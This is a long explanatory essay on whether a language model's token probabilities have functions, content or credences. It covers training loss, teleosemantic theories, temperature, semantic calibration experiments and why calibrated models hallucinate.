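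The divergence can't be negative. For any positive z, ln z ≤ z − 1, and the two sides are equal only when z = 1. Putting q(x) / p(x) for z, and summing over the tokens that occur in the text, we get

Σ p(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] ≤ Σ [q(x) − p(x)] ≤ 0.

The sum on the left is the negative of the divergence, in different units. So the divergence is at least zero, and it is zero only when q(x) = p(x) for every token. The table applies this to four models.

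| Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Entropy of the text | Divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.00 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.34 bits |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.92 bits |

The model that is nearly certain of the true answer does worse than one that treats the two cities as equally likely, so training penalises confidence in the truth when the training text contains both answers.

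We can also see this in the individual steps of training. Each "Canberra" in the text pushes the logit for "Canberra" up in proportion to 1 − q, and each "Sydney" pushes it down in proportion to q. If q is 0.99, the average push is 0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.99 = −0.19, so the probability of "Canberra" falls. The pushes balance only when q is 0.8.

A model can achieve an average loss below 0.72 bits if the earlier text provides more evidence about which city comes next. Suppose that 60 of every 100 cases come from reference works, which always have "Canberra", and 40 come from online chat, where writers split evenly between the two cities. A model that distinguishes these sources can give "Canberra" a probability of 1 in reference works and 0.5 in chat. Its average loss is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits. So training rewards a model for using evidence of who is writing and how much they are likely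 to know.

### An indicator of text

On the simplest reading, the model's probability of 0.8 for "Canberra" is an indicator with no function. It carries information about the training text, much as the height of a mercury column carries information about temperature. If only 60% of writers had put "Canberra", the model would have given it a probability near 0.6. Real models fit their training text only approximately, so this is information in the statistical sense.

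The number also carries some information about Australia. Most writers put "Canberra" because it is the capital, and what they write shapes the model's weights. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that such a chain connects a model even to things it has encountered only through text. But the data processing inequality applies here, as it did to the fuel gauge, so what the model has learned can't carry more information about Australia than its training text does.

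On this reading, a model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 would not be mistaken about anything, just as the jammed branch in the cistern was not mistaken about the water. But developers build base models to predict text and treat a high loss as a failure, so the probabilities, unlike the branch, have at least an assigned function. A user who takes the model's most probable word as the answer to a geography question gives the probabilities another function, and by that standard a model that favours "Sydney" is wrong. Both standards come from people, as the fuel gauge's did. It is harder to say whether training itself sets a standard.

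### A function that concerns only text

If training gives the probabilities a selected function, the obvious candidate is matching the text. Grindrod (2024) reports in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the philosopher Patrick Butlin took a view of this kind in 2021. Butlin thought next-word prediction was an "intralinguistic" task, concerned with how probable words are given other words and not with features of the world. He has since modified his position.

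On this view, the only thing token probabilities can misrepresent is text. If 80% of writers put "Canberra", a model that gives it 0.8 is correct and one that gives it 0.99 is in error, although 0.99 is closer to how confident a well-informed person would be. If 80% had put "Sydney" instead, a model that gave "Sydney" 0.8 would be correct.

Grindrod supports this view by imagining a corpus in a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions don't refer to anything. A model could learn to predict the corpus's tokens and produce new text with the same patterns. The model's developers would use the same training procedure as for English, so the procedure alone can't give a model's states functions that involve the world.

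Grindrod's artificial language shows that next-word prediction doesn't guarantee functions that involve the world, but it doesn't show that a model trained on English lacks them. The functions that training produces may depend on the text as well as on the loss, just as the functions that natural selection produces depend on the environment. Selection follows the same rule everywhere, favouring whatever leaves more offspring, but it can give a frog's visual state the function of detecting prey only where there is prey to catch.

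It is also unclear what "matching the text" means. Short phrases recur, but a passage of several hundred words usually occurs only once in the corpus, so the token that follows it has a frequency of 100%. A model that matched these frequencies exactly would have memorised the corpus, like the barometer with a different label for each of 100 days. Statisticians therefore treat a corpus as a sample from a source distribution, and *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) describes pretraining as an attempt to estimate this distribution. For a passage that nobody has written before, the right probabilities then depend on what people would be likely to write next, which depends on their habits, their mistakes and what they know about Australia. So even on the text reading, whether the probabilities are right depends on facts about writers as well as on the printed words.

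### The redescription fallacy

Some critics go further than Butlin and argue that a base model can't reason because all it does is predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy". One mistake behind it is forgetting that developers usually train models further, though this doesn't matter for a base model. The other is treating the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

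To predict "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to register that the subject is "keys" and not the nearer noun, "cabinet". The loss doesn't directly measure whether the model identifies subjects, but Millière and Buckner think it creates strong pressure for internal states to track them.

Butlin's argument doesn't have to commit this fallacy, because it concerns functions rather than abilities. Millière and Buckner themselves think next-token prediction seems unsuited to giving a model's states functions that involve the world. But if training can select a state for tracking plural subjects because this lowers the loss, it isn't obvious why it couldn't select one for tracking capital cities.

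### Tracking the world to predict the text

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict the next word. For example, some understanding of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook.

They also argue that training is enough like natural selection to produce functions, because weights that reduce prediction error tend to survive. The main difference, in their view, is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in whichever direction lowers the loss. They think this doesn't matter, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. Gradient descent also adjusts one set of weights and never chooses between rivals, but the same is true of learning in a single bird. Anyone who accepts that a bird's learning gives its states functions therefore can't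 easily object to the argument about gradient descent on this ground.

To predict our one sentence, a model needs only to store the proportions 80% and 20%. But writers also mention where the Australian parliament meets, where foreign ambassadors live and which city tourists wrongly expect to be the capital. A state that linked all these topics to one city would help with many predictions, including some in sentences that were not in the model's training data. This recalls Dretske's point about several routes to one goal, because an unlimited number of sentences could activate the state while the city stayed the same.

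In that case, the output could be accurate about text while an internal state behind it was accurate about Australia. One state might represent Canberra as the capital, and another might represent that a fifth of writers get this wrong. Together they would produce a probability of 0.8 for Canberra and 0.2 for wrong answers. However, a model that had only stored these proportions would give the same output, so we can't tell from the 0.8 which kind of model we have.

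There is some evidence that learning to predict can lead a network to track hidden causes. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks of the same general design as language models on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' internal activity came to carry information about the hidden states, in a geometrical arrangement that matched the best possible estimates of them. It also carried information about possible futures beyond the next token. In this experiment, though, the hidden process generated the sequences directly, whereas facts about Australia reach a language model's training text through writers, who may be wrong.

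If every writer believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a model would predict the word after "The capital of Australia is" better with an internal state that tracked this belief than with one that tracked the real capital. So even when most writers are right, the state's content might be "writers take Canberra to be the capital" rather than "Canberra is the capital". The choice between proximal and distal content arises here too, as it did with the bacteria's magnets.

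Millikan approaches this choice by asking what had to be true for the use of a signal to succeed. Diving benefits a beaver only when there is danger, whatever other beavers believe. Predicting "Canberra" lowers the loss whenever "Canberra" comes next, whether or not it is the capital. A model, unlike a beaver, can therefore benefit from sharing a common mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein could reply that, in the model's actual history, writers mostly agreed on Canberra because it was the capital, so this fact helps to explain why the state lowered the loss. That gives some support to reading the state as about Australia, but the case is weaker than the one for reading the beaver's splash as about danger.

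### Words that bring their functions with them

Grindrod agrees with Butlin that training on next-word prediction doesn't give a model mental content. But he argues, using Millikan's theory of language, that the words a model produces can still have meaning. People keep using a word in a certain way because doing so helps both speakers and hearers. Millikan calls this a *stabilizing function*. Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A statement that fails to do this still has the function, because the function comes from the history of such statements, not from the speaker's state of mind.

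According to Grindrod, the function of the word "Canberra" helps explain why a language model produces it. People wrote "Canberra" where they did partly because of its function, and training has made the model sensitive to the factors that led them to write it. If an ant happened to trace the word in the sand, its function wouldn't help explain the marks. Grindrod also contrasts the language model with a bigram model, which looks only at the preceding word. After "is", a bigram model gives the same probabilities whatever came earlier in the sentence, so the function of "Canberra" does little to explain why it produces the word. The difference between the two models seems to be one of degree, since the bigram model's statistics also come from people's meaningful use of words.

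Grindrod also draws on Gareth Evans's distinction between *producers* and *consumers* of a name. People who live in Canberra are producers, because they deal with the city directly and can add to what people know about it. Someone who has only read about Canberra is a consumer but can still use the name to refer to the city. Grindrod thinks that language models are also consumers but, unlike people, are never producers of any name.

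On this account, if a program draws "Sydney" and prints "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the sentence is about Australia and is false, even if no state in the model represents Australia. But the error is in the printed sentence. The probability of 0.2 that the model gave to "Sydney" isn't a word and has no history of use among speakers, so Grindrod's argument doesn't give it content. Similarly, a printing press can produce a false map even though no part of the press is about the land.

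A model's probabilities, its internal states and the sentences it helps to produce could therefore have different contents. In the table, we assume that the function of the probabilities is to match the training text and that the function of one internal state is to track the capital. We also assume that this state marks Canberra as the capital throughout.

| Case | Probabilities | Internal state | Printed sentence |
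|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the program draws "Canberra" | correct | correct | true |
| The model gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the program draws "Sydney" | correct | correct | false |
| The model gives 0.99 and 0.01, and the program draws "Canberra" | incorrect | correct | true |
| Australia moves its capital to Melbourne after training, the model gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the program draws "Canberra" | correct | incorrect | false |

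If the probabilities and the internal state are only indicators, their columns should be blank, because neither can be correct or incorrect.

### From tokens to propositions

Credences attach to propositions, not tokens, so it is unclear whether a token probability could be a credence. Keeling and Street consider three principles that might connect token probabilities to credences, and reject all three.

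Suppose that someone gives a model the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and finds these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "yes", "sure" and other ways of agreeing | 0.14 |
| "No" and other ways of disagreeing | 0.16 |
| "probably" | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" | 0.08 |

The simplest principle equates the model's credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.50. Singling out "Yes" is arbitrary, because "yes" and "sure" express agreement just as well. Adding the probabilities of all such tokens gives 0.64. But the probabilities of agreement and disagreement then add up to only 0.80, because other tokens have the remaining 0.20. Dividing the probability of agreement by this total gives 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80.

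Dividing was meant to leave out tokens that have no bearing on the question, but "probably" does have a bearing on it, since it expresses an attitude of its own. To include it, we would have to combine the 0.12 that the model gives to "probably" with the degree of confidence that the word expresses, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do this. There is also no single correct way to ask the question. "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" means the same thing, but a model may give different probabilities after it.

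Researchers who measure semantic calibration group answers by meaning, which deals with part of this problem. A defender of credences might also say that Keeling and Street ask for too much. People's credences don't exactly match their words either, but we can still learn something about a person's confidence from how readily she says "yes". An imperfect indicator of a credence would be enough for many purposes.

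A more serious problem is that a base model treats a question as more text to continue, so the probability of "Yes" reflects how people tend to answer such questions. If a fifth of writers think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, even a model that were completely confident in Canberra would predict the text best by giving those writers' answer a probability of 0.2. A perfect way to combine "Yes", "sure" and "probably" would still not separate the model's confidence about the capital from its estimate of what people write.

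One could avoid the gap between tokens and propositions by treating the 0.8 as a credence in a proposition about text, that the next word is "Canberra". Keeling and Street consider the related idea that researchers who talk about a model's confidence are only using shorthand for token probabilities. They reject it because researchers also ascribe credences in propositions about things other than text, such as who directed a film. Treating the 0.8 as a credence about the next word would give it a proposition as its object, but the number would still have to function as a degree of belief, and Hofweber and colleagues' example of the imagined chef showed that not every representation is a belief.

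### The temperature setting

Keeling and Street's other difficulty is that users can change a model's output probabilities by changing the temperature. The softmax formula makes the probability of token k proportional to exp(xₖ / T), where xₖ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens, a and b, is therefore

qₐ / q_b = exp[(xₐ − x_b) / T].

At a temperature of 1, our model gives "Canberra" four times the probability of "Sydney". Halving the temperature squares this ratio to 16, and doubling the temperature instead reduces the ratio to its square root, 2.

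| Temperature | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.89 bits |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.78 bits |

As the temperature approaches zero, "Canberra" gets nearly all the probability, and at very high temperatures the two cities become almost equally likely. Changing the temperature does not change the model's weights. Keeling and Street argue that if a model has credences, they should be encoded in its weights and should not depend on a temperature the user chooses.

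The temperature that developers used in training, typically 1, isn't arbitrary, because training adjusted the probabilities at that setting. The temperature at which the probabilities are read has to match the one used in training, but it doesn't have to be 1. If the developers had trained the model at a temperature of 2, the logits would have ended up twice as far apart, and the model would have given probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 2.

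Training makes one temperature correct for matching the text, but it doesn't make that temperature correct for other purposes. At 0.5, the model predicts text less well but gives the true answer a higher probability. Lowering the temperature favours the most probable answer, whether or not it is true. If 60% of writers gave a wrong answer to some question and the rest gave the right one, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the probability of the wrong answer from 0.60 to about 0.69. Changing the temperature relabels the model's outputs, like changing the marks on a barometer, and training at a temperature of 1 fixes the labels for text.

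A program's way of drawing tokens can have similar effects. In *top-p sampling*, the program draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, p. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.8 and p is 0.75, that set contains only "Canberra", so the program prints it every time. Someone who judged the model's confidence by how often it repeated an answer would get 100%, which is higher than the token probability. Setting p to 1 removes this distortion. But Keeling and Street note that even with both settings at 1, we would need a positive reason to think that the frequencies of a model's answers reveal its credences.

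### The probability of a word and the probability of an event

Many researchers treat token probabilities as estimates of how likely events are, without claiming that models have credences. Wagner and Abend argue that this is also a mistake, using the example of a biased coin. To add numbers to their example, suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but writers prefer to report heads, so 70% of the tosses in the text are heads. A model that matches the text will give "heads" a probability of 0.7.

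Now suppose the text consists of predictions by people who want to be right as often as possible. They should always say "heads", which is right 60% of the time. If they said "heads" on a random 60% of occasions, they would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that matched these predictions perfectly would give "heads" a probability of 1. So the best probability for "heads" could be 0.7 or 1, depending on the kind of text, while the coin's probability of landing heads remains 0.6.

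Wagner and Abend also give real examples of the gap. Researchers have found that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. If 10% of people believe that the earth is flat, a model that matched people's answers would give "flat" a probability of 0.1, although the evidence makes a flat earth far less likely than that.

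Predictions in a text normally match the probabilities of events only if the writers' estimates are right and the writers predict each outcome as often as they think it will happen. Wagner and Abend point out that people who aim at accuracy have no reason to distribute their predictions this way, even if their estimates are perfect.

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write out a probability, such as "60%", instead of reading one off its token probabilities. The written number is then at least meant to be about the coin. But the probability that a base model writes "60%" also reflects what people write, so the answer can repeat a common misconception about chances. They accept that in practice the method depends on extensive further training.

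A base model's probabilities might still match the truth fairly well. Suppose that for each of 100 questions, the most common answer makes up 80% of the answers in the text. If the most common answer is right for 80 of the questions, a model that matches the text will be perfectly calibrated on them, even if none of its states has the function of tracking the truth. If it is right for 95, the same model will be underconfident. A base model's calibration could therefore come from how agreement among writers happens to relate to truth.

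## Answer probabilities that match accuracy: the calibration experiments

Rewarding a base model only for matching text does not guarantee that its probabilities will match how often its answers are true, but in experiments they often do. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where a single token is the whole answer. Further training can worsen calibration. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) reprint two curves from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showing that the model was worse calibrated on a multiple-choice test after reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its own outputs) than before.

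Calibration is harder to test on open-ended questions, because "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer but have separate probabilities. In the Apple paper *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. They presented the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

### Counting answers by meaning

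Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia 50 times, at a temperature of 1. The model answers Canberra 40 times, in various wordings, Sydney nine times and Melbourne once. The most common answer, Canberra, has a share of 80%, which is the model's "semantic confidence". The researcher repeats this for thousands of questions and checks each most common answer against a reference answer. The model is semantically calibrated if the most common answer is right for 80% of the questions on which its share is 80%, and likewise for every other share.

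The test does not use the 18% share for Sydney. Nakkiran and colleagues also define a stricter kind of calibration that covers every answer's share, but they think it is too strong to hold in general.

A program extracted the answer from short replies and from chains of thought (replies that include written-out reasoning), and a second language model extracted it from full-sentence replies. In mathematics, the researchers could compare the extracted answers directly. In other subjects, the second model also judged which answers meant the same thing, so the confidence depends partly on its judgement. If it had treated "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" as different answers, the most common answer would have had a smaller share, even though the tested model was the same. With 50 replies, chance can also easily make a share of 80% too high or too low by 5 or 6 percentage points, so the results apply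 to large sets of questions, not to any single one.

The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder and mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions picked by people because they were difficult for earlier OpenAI models (SimpleQA). They tested base and post-trained models, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each prompt began with five example questions and answers, which showed the model whether to reply in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or, for mathematics only, with a chain of thought. The researchers ran more than 650 experiments in all.

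They measured miscalibration with a smoothed version of the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% confident on half of the questions and gets 80% of them right, and is 60% confident on the other half and gets 60% right. Its expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Only base models that answered directly had reliably small calibration errors.

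| Model | Style of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or phrase | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Chain of thought | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Word, phrase or sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained | Chain of thought | Underconfident on school mathematics, overconfident on harder mathematics |

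Among base models that answered directly, calibration had no clear relation to size or accuracy. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A small model gets fewer questions right, but its answers also vary more, so its confidence is lower. Earlier studies with multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated.

Chains of thought made base models *under*confident because the most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the answers. If that share is 60% and the answer is right 98% of the time, the model is badly calibrated, even though its most common answer is very reliable.

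Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model to see which kind of further training harms calibration. The base version was well calibrated, and a version that developers had trained to predict the text of sample conversations was more or less well calibrated too. The third version had also gone through *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour the responses that raters preferred, and its calibration was much worse.

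Post-training doesn't always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their post-trained versions at sorting messages by what the user wants. Calibration got worse in five pairs and better in three. In one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, post-training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.173 to 0.066. This study used a rougher measure of confidence, so it doesn't contradict the Apple results.

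### Why training might close the gap

The proposed explanation starts with a model that is not calibrated. Suppose that when its most common answer has a 70% share, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would then predict the reference answers better if it gave that answer slightly less probability in all such cases.

We can work out how much it would gain. Let c be the share of the commonest answer, and let a be how often that answer matches the reference. Multiply the probability of every wording of the commonest answer by e^τ, where a negative τ makes the answer less likely, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average loss changes by

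ln(1 − c + c e^τ) − aτ.

When τ is 0, this is 0 and its slope is c − a. If c is greater than a, as in our example, a small negative τ lowers the loss. If c equals a, the slope is zero, and no value of τ lowers the loss because the curve bends upwards everywhere. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best correction reduces the share to 60% and the loss by about 0.03 bits per answer.

A model that writes one token at a time can't adjust whole answers directly. To make "Paris" a less likely answer to a question about France, it has to start with the first token of the reply. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the correction multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

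1 + (e^τ − 1) g,

and then rescales. Here g is the probability that the reply will end up giving the commonest answer if that token comes next. In our example e^τ is about 0.64. If "Paris" has a share of 70%, the opening token "Paris" has a g of 1, so its factor is 0.64. "Rome" has a g of 0 and a factor of 1. "The" could begin any of the answers, so its g is about 0.7 and its factor is 0.75. Rescaling divides all three by 0.75, which lowers the probability of "Paris" by about 14%, raises that of "Rome" by a third and leaves "The" as it was.

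To make this correction, a model needs information about which answer it is likely to give before it writes the answer. It could plausibly have this information when the answer is a word or a sentence. This is much less plausible with a chain of thought, since the point of writing out the reasoning is to reach an answer that the model could not have produced at once.

### What is proved, conjectured and tested

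Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss, even one that varies with the level of confidence. They also prove that a model with access to the values of g could make the correction with little extra computation.

They don't prove that training finds such corrections. They assume that pretraining makes every easy improvement, which earlier work partly supports, and that a correction that is easy to compute is also easy to learn. They also assume that the test questions resemble the training text closely enough that a low loss on one means a low loss on the other.

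The experiments fit the theory, but some of them test it only weakly. The theory neither predicts nor rules out calibration after reinforcement learning, so either result would be consistent with it. The results for chains of thought are better evidence, because the same base models were calibrated on the same kind of mathematics when they had to answer immediately.

In a further experiment, the researchers tested the role of foresight more directly. They added *adapters*, small sets of extra weights, to base models and trained each adapter to produce its model's likely final answers straight from the question, whether or not those answers were right. Across 15 combinations of model size and answer style, the models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. However, the combinations that did badly on both measures were the chains of thought and the smallest model's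 sentences, so the correlation may largely reflect a difference between chains of thought and the other answer styles.

### By-product or function?

Whether a state has a selected function depends on why training kept it. If the theory is right, training closes the gap between confidence and accuracy because this lowers the loss. Calibration would then be selected for, rather than a side effect like the sound of a heartbeat. But in the proof, accuracy means agreement with the answers in the training text, whether or not they are true. If a model learned from quiz books whose answers were often wrong, the same process would calibrate it to the wrong answers.

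Nakkiran and colleagues say that models may well be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions about common misconceptions, because it doesn't resemble the training text in the way the theory requires.

The proof also works for any way of grouping answers, such as by their first letter. If a model could predict the first letter of its own answer, the theory would predict that it is calibrated about first letters too, but it would be strange to conclude that its probabilities are *for* indicating first letters. Grouping answers by meaning is more useful to us, but the theory treats it like any other grouping.

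These probabilities are, however, more like a person's uncertainty than the 0.8 for "Canberra" was. The 0.8 matched a disagreement among writers. An obscure trivia question may appear in the training text only once, with one answer, so there is no disagreement to match. If a model gives its most common answer to such a question 70% of the time, the other 30% reflects what it failed to learn. The frequencies of a calibrated model's answers then carry information, at least in the statistical sense, about how far to trust what it did learn.

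We can use the test from the barometer example to check whether calibration is more than relabelling. The test is whether one set of labels works in many subjects for which nobody made a table. Base models seem to pass, since a single model can be calibrated on both trivia and mathematics. But Nakkiran and colleagues can explain this without assuming that the model has a general sense of being right. If a model can distinguish trivia from mathematics, training can correct its confidence in each separately. The training text, in effect, supplies past results for every subject the model can recognise. A stronger test would use subjects that the training text does not cover.

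It is also unclear which state would have the function. Researchers compute the share from 50 replies, and no single reply contains it. The theory requires something inside the model that carries information about its coming answer, and the adapters show that such information is easy to extract. But information about which answer the model will give is different from information about whether that answer is right. A person can be sure she will say "Sydney" without knowing whether it is correct.

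### Giving the shares a job

A developer can give the shares a function, just as a driver gives one to a fuel gauge. Suppose she builds a reference service that displays the most common answer with its share as a confidence reading, and sends any answer below 60% to a librarian. The share then has the function of indicating how likely the answer is to be true. One wrong answer at 80% doesn't show that the reading has failed, since about a fifth of the answers at that level should be wrong, but a much higher error rate does.

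The table gives invented figures for three sets of 100 questions, on all of which the model's commonest answer has a share of 80%.

| Questions | Commonest answer agrees with the training text | Commonest answer is true | Judged by the text | Judged by the developer's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trivia | 80 | 80 | calibrated | calibrated |
| Popular misconceptions | 80 | 15 | calibrated | overconfident |
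| Facts that have changed since training | 80 | 40 | calibrated | overconfident |

The developer should also display the most common answer rather than a single random reply, just as someone predicting tosses of the biased coin should always say "heads". If two answers have calibrated shares of 70% and 30%, the more common answer is right 70% of the time, but a random reply is right only 58% of the time.

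Other researchers have used base models' probabilities in similar ways. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from a base model to calibrate confidence. It also describes an earlier method, which adjusts the temperature of a post-trained model until its probabilities approximate those of the base model. That method needs both models to favour the same next token, so it works mainly for multiple-choice questions. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model during training for a combination of consistent and correct answers. This training might give the shares a new selected function as well as an assigned one.

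### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala prove that, under certain conditions, a calibrated model must sometimes state falsehoods, or "hallucinate". They use a different kind of calibration from the Apple experiments. In their theorem, a model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives any particular probability occur in text with that same probability on average.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate which sandwich in which café last Tuesday. Nobody can work out a fact of this kind from other facts. Kalai and Vempala also assume that:

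- the training text contains no falsehoods, and no document has more than one such fact;
- there are far more false statements of this kind than true ones;
- after training, every statement that was not in the text is equally likely to be true, and none is expected to be more frequent than another;
- the model writes without a prompt.

Let M be the proportion of the n facts in the training text that appear exactly once. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

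rate of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n.

M matters because of a 1953 result by the statistician I. J. Good. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appear only once, then about 20% of the facts in future text will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that are not in its training text. Almost all of these statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. For example, if the training text contains a million facts, false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%.

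The bound can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a program that is almost perfectly calibrated and states falsehoods at a rate no greater than M. A model could avoid falsehoods by only repeating sentences from its training text, but it would be miscalibrated, because it would give no probability to the new facts that make up 20% of future text. The theorem doesn't apply to facts that follow rules, such as which of two numbers is larger, and it gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala think that most published books and articles are mentioned many times, so models that invent references must do so for some other reason.

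Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, allow for prompts and for the reply "I don't know". A model that always gave this reply would never state a falsehood, but it would be very bad at matching text. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that calibration isn't essential to the result. In the same setting, any model that produces statements outside its training text will very probably produce false ones, so making it less calibrated reduces false statements only if it also stops producing new ones. They also stress that the framework has no independent notion of truth, because it counts any statement that the source of the text could produce as a "fact".

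The theorem affects what counts as an error. If the function of a model's probabilities is to match text, a model that makes up what someone ate for lunch may be working perfectly. Kalai and Vempala note that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if the goal is to predict text.

This doesn't make the invented sentence true, or show that nothing has gone wrong. Most of the beavers' splashes were false too, although selection favoured splashing. But false alarms wasted the beavers' energy, and a bird that fails to recognise a monarch and eats it gets sick. In pretraining, the loss never includes the model's own statements, so it can't penalise false ones. If the invented lunch is an error, the standard must come from somewhere else, such as the history of the words or the reader's purposes.

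### Do the probabilities fit together?

Calibration is weak evidence that a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. According to the axioms of probability, the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. A person might be 70% confident that a claim is true and 60% confident that it is false. She would then pay 70p for a bet that returns £1 if the claim is true and 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it is false, and would lose 30p whichever bet won.

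A system can be calibrated and still give a claim and its negation probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose 50 of 100 claims are true. When asked whether each claim is true, the system always gives a probability of 50%. When asked whether each claim is false, it gives 90% for 50 of the claims, 45 of which are false, and 10% for the other 50, 5 of which are false. It is perfectly calibrated on both questions, but its two probabilities add up to 140% for half of the claims and 60% for the rest.

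In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev and Qwen3.8-27B for such mistakes. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and its developer trained it to make calibrated decisions. Qwen3.8-27B is a general-purpose language model. The researchers used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For each label, they asked both whether it applied and whether it did not.

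| System and source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "No" to both questions | "Yes" to both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 of 480 pairs | 31 of 480 pairs |
| Qwen, probability of the first token | 0.293 | 196 of 480 pairs | 4 of 480 pairs |
| Qwen, probability written out in the reply | 0.122 | 10 of 480 pairs | 47 of 480 pairs |

Jev did best, but when Li and colleagues asked it about each label separately, its probabilities for the three labels of an item added up to 1.14 on average. Results also vary between models, and Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

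These tests did not cover base models' answer shares. The shares for a single question add up to 100% because they are proportions of the same 50 replies. But the share for "Canberra" need not be consistent with how often the model says "yes" when asked whether Canberra is the capital.

Incoherence alone doesn't show that a system has no credences. People give probabilities that add up to more than 1 when they judge three or more possibilities separately, and we still think they have degrees of belief. The disagreement between Qwen's two sets of numbers is a bigger problem. Its first-token probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to less than 1 on average, and its written ones add up to more than 1. If the model has a credence in the statement, at least one of these is a poor measure of it, and we can't tell which from calibration on one form of question.

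## A model trained on feedback: whether truth becomes the standard

A base model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 has matched the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining would penalise any higher probability. Developers then train most models again, with a different measure of success. In training on human ratings, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights to raise the reward its responses receive, while keeping its behaviour fairly close to the original. In training on checked answers, a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

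This second round of selection favours different probabilities from pretraining. Suppose the model can't tell the questions in a group apart, and one answer is right for 60% of them while its only rival is right for the other 40%. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. Pretraining on the same answers would have brought q to 0.6. This is one likely reason further training can spoil semantic calibration.

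With feedback, training also depends on what the model itself writes, much as the bird's learning depended on what it ate in Dretske's account. If training rewards some responses because they are true, the states that help produce them might acquire the function of representing the world accurately.

### Belief and the standard of truth

Hofweber and colleagues think that training on feedback can turn a model's representations into beliefs. They first reject a simpler argument, that a model seems to know the capital of France because we can get the answer from it, and that whoever knows something also believes it. We can get the answer from a dictionary too, but a dictionary knows nothing. Like tracks in the snow, it carries information that people can use.

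Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what would make one of these states defective. A belief is defective if it is false, but the states of a base model only have to help predict text. If a base model contained a false picture of the world that was simpler than an accurate one and predicted the training text better, nothing would be wrong with it by the standard of pretraining. An accurate picture might usually predict better, but its accuracy would only be a means to better prediction. They conclude that a base model generally has no beliefs, even if it contains a model of the world.

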